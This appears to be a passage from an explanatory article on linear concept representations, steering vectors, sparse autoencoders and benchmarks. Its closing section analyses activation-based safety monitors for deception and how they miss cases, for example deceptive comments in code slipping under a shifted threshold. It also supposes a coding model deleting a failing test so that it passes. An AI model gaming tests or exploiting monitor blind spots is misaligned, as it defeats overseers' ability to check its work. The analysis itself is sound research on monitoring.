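To detect the concept in a new text, the analyst calculates v_C · a for each token's activations a. To steer the model, the analyst replaces a with a + αv_C, where α sets the strength. Suppose tokens in texts about the Golden Gate Bridge average (3, 1) in a layer with two activations, and tokens in other texts average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives v_C = (1, 0). A token at (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5, and steering with α = 4 moves it to (6.5, 4).

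A single word can replace the set of texts. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for a word such as "Jupiter" by subtracting the average activations for 100 other words from that word's activations. They then adjusted an image until its activations in Gemma 3, a model that reads both text and images, pointed in the same direction as the vector. Even when they used the first layer, a different model that was told to look for an animal recognised the intended one in about half of the animal images. The vectors therefore contain more than the word's spelling.

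### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state it in two parts. Every concept that a language model represents lies along a one-dimensional line in activation space, and the activations are a sum of a few such concepts at a time:

a = f₁(x) v₁ + f₂(x) v₂ + …

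Here v₁, v₂ and so on are fixed directions, f₁(x) is the strength of the first concept in text x, and most of the strengths are zero. Directions can far outnumber activations if they are nearly perpendicular. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear function must be able to read each concept.

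People also use "linear" in several senses. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three: word pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ in the same direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector changes the concept and no other. They connect the three at the model's output, where each word has its own vector and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the activations. The log odds of "queen" over "king" therefore equal the dot product of the activations with the difference between the two word vectors. If that difference has the same direction for every such pair, the dot product of the activations with that direction measures gender.

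A direction that measures a concept may still be the wrong one to use for steering. Suppose switching from a male to a female word changes the word vector by (1, 0), and switching from English to French changes it by (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises the log odds of both female over male and French over English by 1. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on language. Park and colleagues convert the measuring direction into the steering direction by redefining angles so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They found linear representations of various concepts in LLaMA-2.

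*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One reason it gives is that probes and steering vectors change in different ways when the units of the activations change. Suppose an engineer doubles a layer's first activation and halves the later weights that multiply it, so that the output stays the same. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same reading. The vectors were identical before the change and are 37 degrees apart after it, so the angle between a probe and a steering vector depends partly on the units.

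Much evidence indicates that language models represent many concepts at least roughly linearly. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes linear probes that recovered places and dates from language models' activations, and one that distinguished true from false statements on many topics. One theoretical reason, given in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, is that in a simplified model of language, training to predict the next token favours linear representations.

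Evidence from the arrangement of the vectors is weaker. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the hypothesis to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them. In their theory, the vectors for the members of a category form the corners of a solid shape. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such shapes and right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and random directions in a large layer are nearly perpendicular.

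### Seven days on a circle

Engels and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. No single direction preserves this order. Along the direction through Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value.

To test whether models use the circle, researchers gave them 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. At early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with the other day's. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so finding a shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

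The circle contradicts only the claim that every concept lies along a line. It fits in a plane, so two vectors describe it, and the activations can still be a sum of concepts. It is unclear how common such shapes are. The researchers found circles for months and for the years of the twentieth century, but few other shapes they could interpret.

A vector that detects a concept can still fail to steer a model toward it when the concepts lie on a circle. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow in order at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Subtracting the mean of the other six days from Monday gives the vector (1.17, 0), and Monday has the highest value along it. Adding this vector once to Thursday's point, (−0.90, 0.43), gives (0.27, 0.43), whose angle is closest to Tuesday's. Adding it twice gives an angle closest to Monday's. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral reads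 the day from the angle, so adding the vector only once could produce Tuesday instead of Monday.

Researchers have since reported other curved features, including a helix for numbers. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifted slightly towards Tuesday, as if the weekday circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays have any meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the activations by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts.

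They then moved the activations halfway to the next day, which changed the model's predicted hour by at most about a minute. A step of the same length along a separate direction for "early" and "late" changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are also separate in ordinary language, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

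### What an autoencoder's design assumes

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled texts, but each design can miss concepts whose activations don't have the shape it assumes. Hindupur and colleagues point out that a design can miss even a concept that follows a single direction.

For example, suppose a model represents loudness along one direction, with unrelated texts near 0, whispering near 1 and shouting near 3. Each entry in a ReLU autoencoder is active on only one side of a flat boundary. An entry with its boundary at 2 can isolate shouting, but no entry can isolate whispering, because any entry that is active for whispering and not for unrelated texts is also active for shouting. So even if the linear representation hypothesis is true, such an autoencoder may not give every concept its own entry.

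Hindupur and colleagues also trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for parts of speech, which formed clusters with different numbers of dimensions. SpaDE, which is based on distance to stored points, had entries that matched the parts of speech perfectly, while the best entries of the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders matched less well. If an autoencoder has no entry for "deception", the model may still represent deception in a form the autoencoder can't isolate.

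The design also limits what an autoencoder can reconstruct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* notes that a dictionary of directions can reconstruct points at any distance, while a dictionary of landmarks can only reconstruct points inside the shape the landmarks enclose. If a text produces activations far outside that shape, an autoencoder that uses landmarks will reconstruct them with a large error.

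### AxBench and its 2026 challenger

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared simple vectors, sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning and prompting on the same concepts. The comparison covered two sizes of Gemma 2, with two layers in each and 500 concepts per layer. Another language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that learn from labelled texts got 144 examples per concept, half of which did not contain the concept. The detection test included difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense.

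To evaluate steering, a language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A vector that makes the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence therefore scores 0 if the sentences are incoherent.

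Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Vectors such as the difference of means worked best for detection. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means on both tasks. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both detection and steering. It was the only vector method that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning at steering.

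This comparison tests an autoencoder's labels as well as its directions. The concepts came from descriptions that a language model wrote for the autoencoders' entries. If a description is wrong, the entry will do badly on the concept it is labeled with, even if it would represent another concept very well. The simple vectors didn't have this problem, because the analysts fitted them to texts written for each concept.

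Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced those descriptions with labels from people. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 and matched the autoencoder's entries to users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches among entries that showed signs of affecting the output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. Steering with these entries came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but prompting was still better.

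Jørgensen and Hansen's result partly overturns AxBench's conclusion about sparse autoencoders, but not its ranking of prompting first. Their task was also easier than an engineer's, because they selected the entries that looked most promising, whereas an engineer usually starts with a concept and needs an entry for it. They showed that autoencoders contain good steering vectors, but not that they contain one for every concept a safety team needs.

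### A few tokens contain most of the signal

Detection produces a score for each token, and the analyst has to combine these scores into one answer for the whole text. Averaging can miss a concept that appears in only a few tokens. Suppose two tokens in a 50-token message score 10 for "joy" and the rest score 0. The average is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the message. A message in which every token scores 0.6 passes, even though no token scores high.

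Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that reliable signals of a concept are usually concentrated in a few tokens with extremely high scores. In one collection of images, they compared the tokens, which are small image patches, that show a concept with those from images without it. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches with the concept scored as high as the top 2% of the others. But most images with the concept had at least one patch that did.

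They therefore based detection on the highest-scoring token. The table shows F1 scores for vectors from linear classifiers in a version of Llama 3.2 that reads text and images. The summary token's activations represent the whole input.

| Collection | Average of tokens | Summary token | Prompting | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
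| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest token also did best on the two other collections in the main comparison. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of tokens with the concept exceeded the threshold. But the threshold hardly affected the results for sparse autoencoder entries, probably because training already makes these entries sparse.

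Goldberg and colleagues trace the extreme scores to attention, the part of a language model that mixes information between tokens. Suppose an attention head reads a concept's direction and writes the result back along it. If token i scores s_i, its new score is

s_i + λ Σ_j w_ij s_j

where λ is the strength of the head, and the weights w_ij are proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j) and add up to 1 for each token. With λ = γ = 1 and 100 tokens, of which 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, the new scores are about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.57, while the gap below them grows only to 1.13. The theory explains how an initial difference grows across layers but not where it comes from.

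Scoring a text by its highest-scoring token risks false alarms in long texts. If each unrelated token has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, a 100-token text without the concept has an 87% chance of triggering the detector. A threshold chosen on short messages may therefore be far too low for a long document.

### When a detector's vector changes the output

A vector can detect a concept well but steer badly. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting a vector's effect into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small step along the vector, the change in this probability is approximately

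capacity × responsiveness × alignment

All three factors weight each possible next token by its current probability. Capacity is the standard deviation of the changes in the tokens' logits. Responsiveness is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the others. Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and that variable.

Suppose a step raises the logit of "green" by 1 and leaves the other logits alone. If "green" has a probability of 20%, capacity and responsiveness are both 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the step raises the probability at a rate of 0.16. If "green" has a probability of 0.1%, capacity and responsiveness are both about 0.03, and the rate is only 0.001. The same step raises a word's probability much less when the context makes that word unlikely.

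Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models, using difference-of-means vectors and 16,000 texts. For each factor, they compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. The formula predicts this pattern for tiny steps, and in the experiment it also held for the larger steps that people use to steer.

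The best direction for a concept also depended heavily on the text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. Adding a vector at an earlier word can also have more effect than adding it at the final position. In one prompt, box A is blue and box B is green, and the model must give the colour of box A. Adding the "green" vector at the word "green" promoted the answer "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the final position, where capacity was higher but alignment was much lower.

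Shafran and Geva used these results to improve probes by restricting each one to the 128 directions with the highest capacity. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. The restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference of means, so the simpler vector may be enough for steering alone.

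The word list limits what the experiment can show about behaviour. A vector for deception might change which facts a model leaves out of a reply without making any word on the list more likely. To test for that, someone has to read the steered replies and compare them with the facts the model had.

### A list of detectors as a safety monitor

A safety team could run detectors for concepts such as deception, anger and violence on everything a deployed model reads and writes. An alarm would be a reason to examine a text more closely, but only weak evidence of the model's intentions, because a vector fitted to angry texts detects anger in the text, whoever expresses it. For example, a "deception" vector fitted to stories about liars may trigger an alarm when the model summarises a detective novel.

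The truth probes described in *Beyond the Black Box* distinguish true statements from false ones, but they don't close this gap, because a model can mislead a user with true statements and can say something false by mistake. The survey also reports that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly readable early in training, so a model can represent such a concept long before anyone has trained it to behave accordingly.

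A detector for rare behaviour produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million replies, it flags 90 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. The detector still reduces the number of replies to check from a million to about 10,000, which could make a slower, more accurate second check practical.

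Researchers can also ask the model what is in its activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a team from Anthropic, MIT and elsewhere added concept vectors for words such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the steering strength used for one comparison, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reported the injection in 10.8% of trials and never reported one that wasn't there. It also named the concept in 4.6% of trials.

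Those rates were low partly because of how the model had been trained to respond. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3%. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported injections about equally often whether or not one had occurred. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The experiment tested inserted vectors, and a model may be better or worse at reporting concepts that arise from its own processing.

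Reading the activations directly avoids relying on the model's answer, but the list of detectors still has to include the right concept. Suppose a coding model learns to make a failing test pass by deleting the test. If the list covers only deception, anger and violence, deleting a test may change the activations only in directions that these detectors don't measure, so the lack of a detection would not be evidence that the code was safe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the number of concepts a model represents can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. If it does, even a list of thousands could leave out most of them.

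A detector can fail on unfamiliar text even when its concept is on the list, as happened with the "plural" vector that Karlekar and colleagues tested. Surrounding text can also shift the scores directly. Gupta and colleagues collected web excerpts that ended in a weekday and found that the points for any one day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart.

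Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days in the same way. The researchers showed this by putting each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. A monitor for deception can't apply the same correction, because it has only one version of each reply.

Suppose deception raises a detector's score from 0 to 2 in ordinary conversation, and the alarm threshold is 1. If computer code shifts every score down by 1.5, a deceptive comment in a program scores 0.5 and passes unnoticed. If legal documents shift every score up by 1.5, even honest ones score 1.5 and set off the alarm. Developers could find such shifts by tracking the average score for each kind of text, then adjust the threshold to correct for them. They would need labelled examples of deceptive code and deceptive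 legal documents to check whether deception still raises the score by 2 in those texts.
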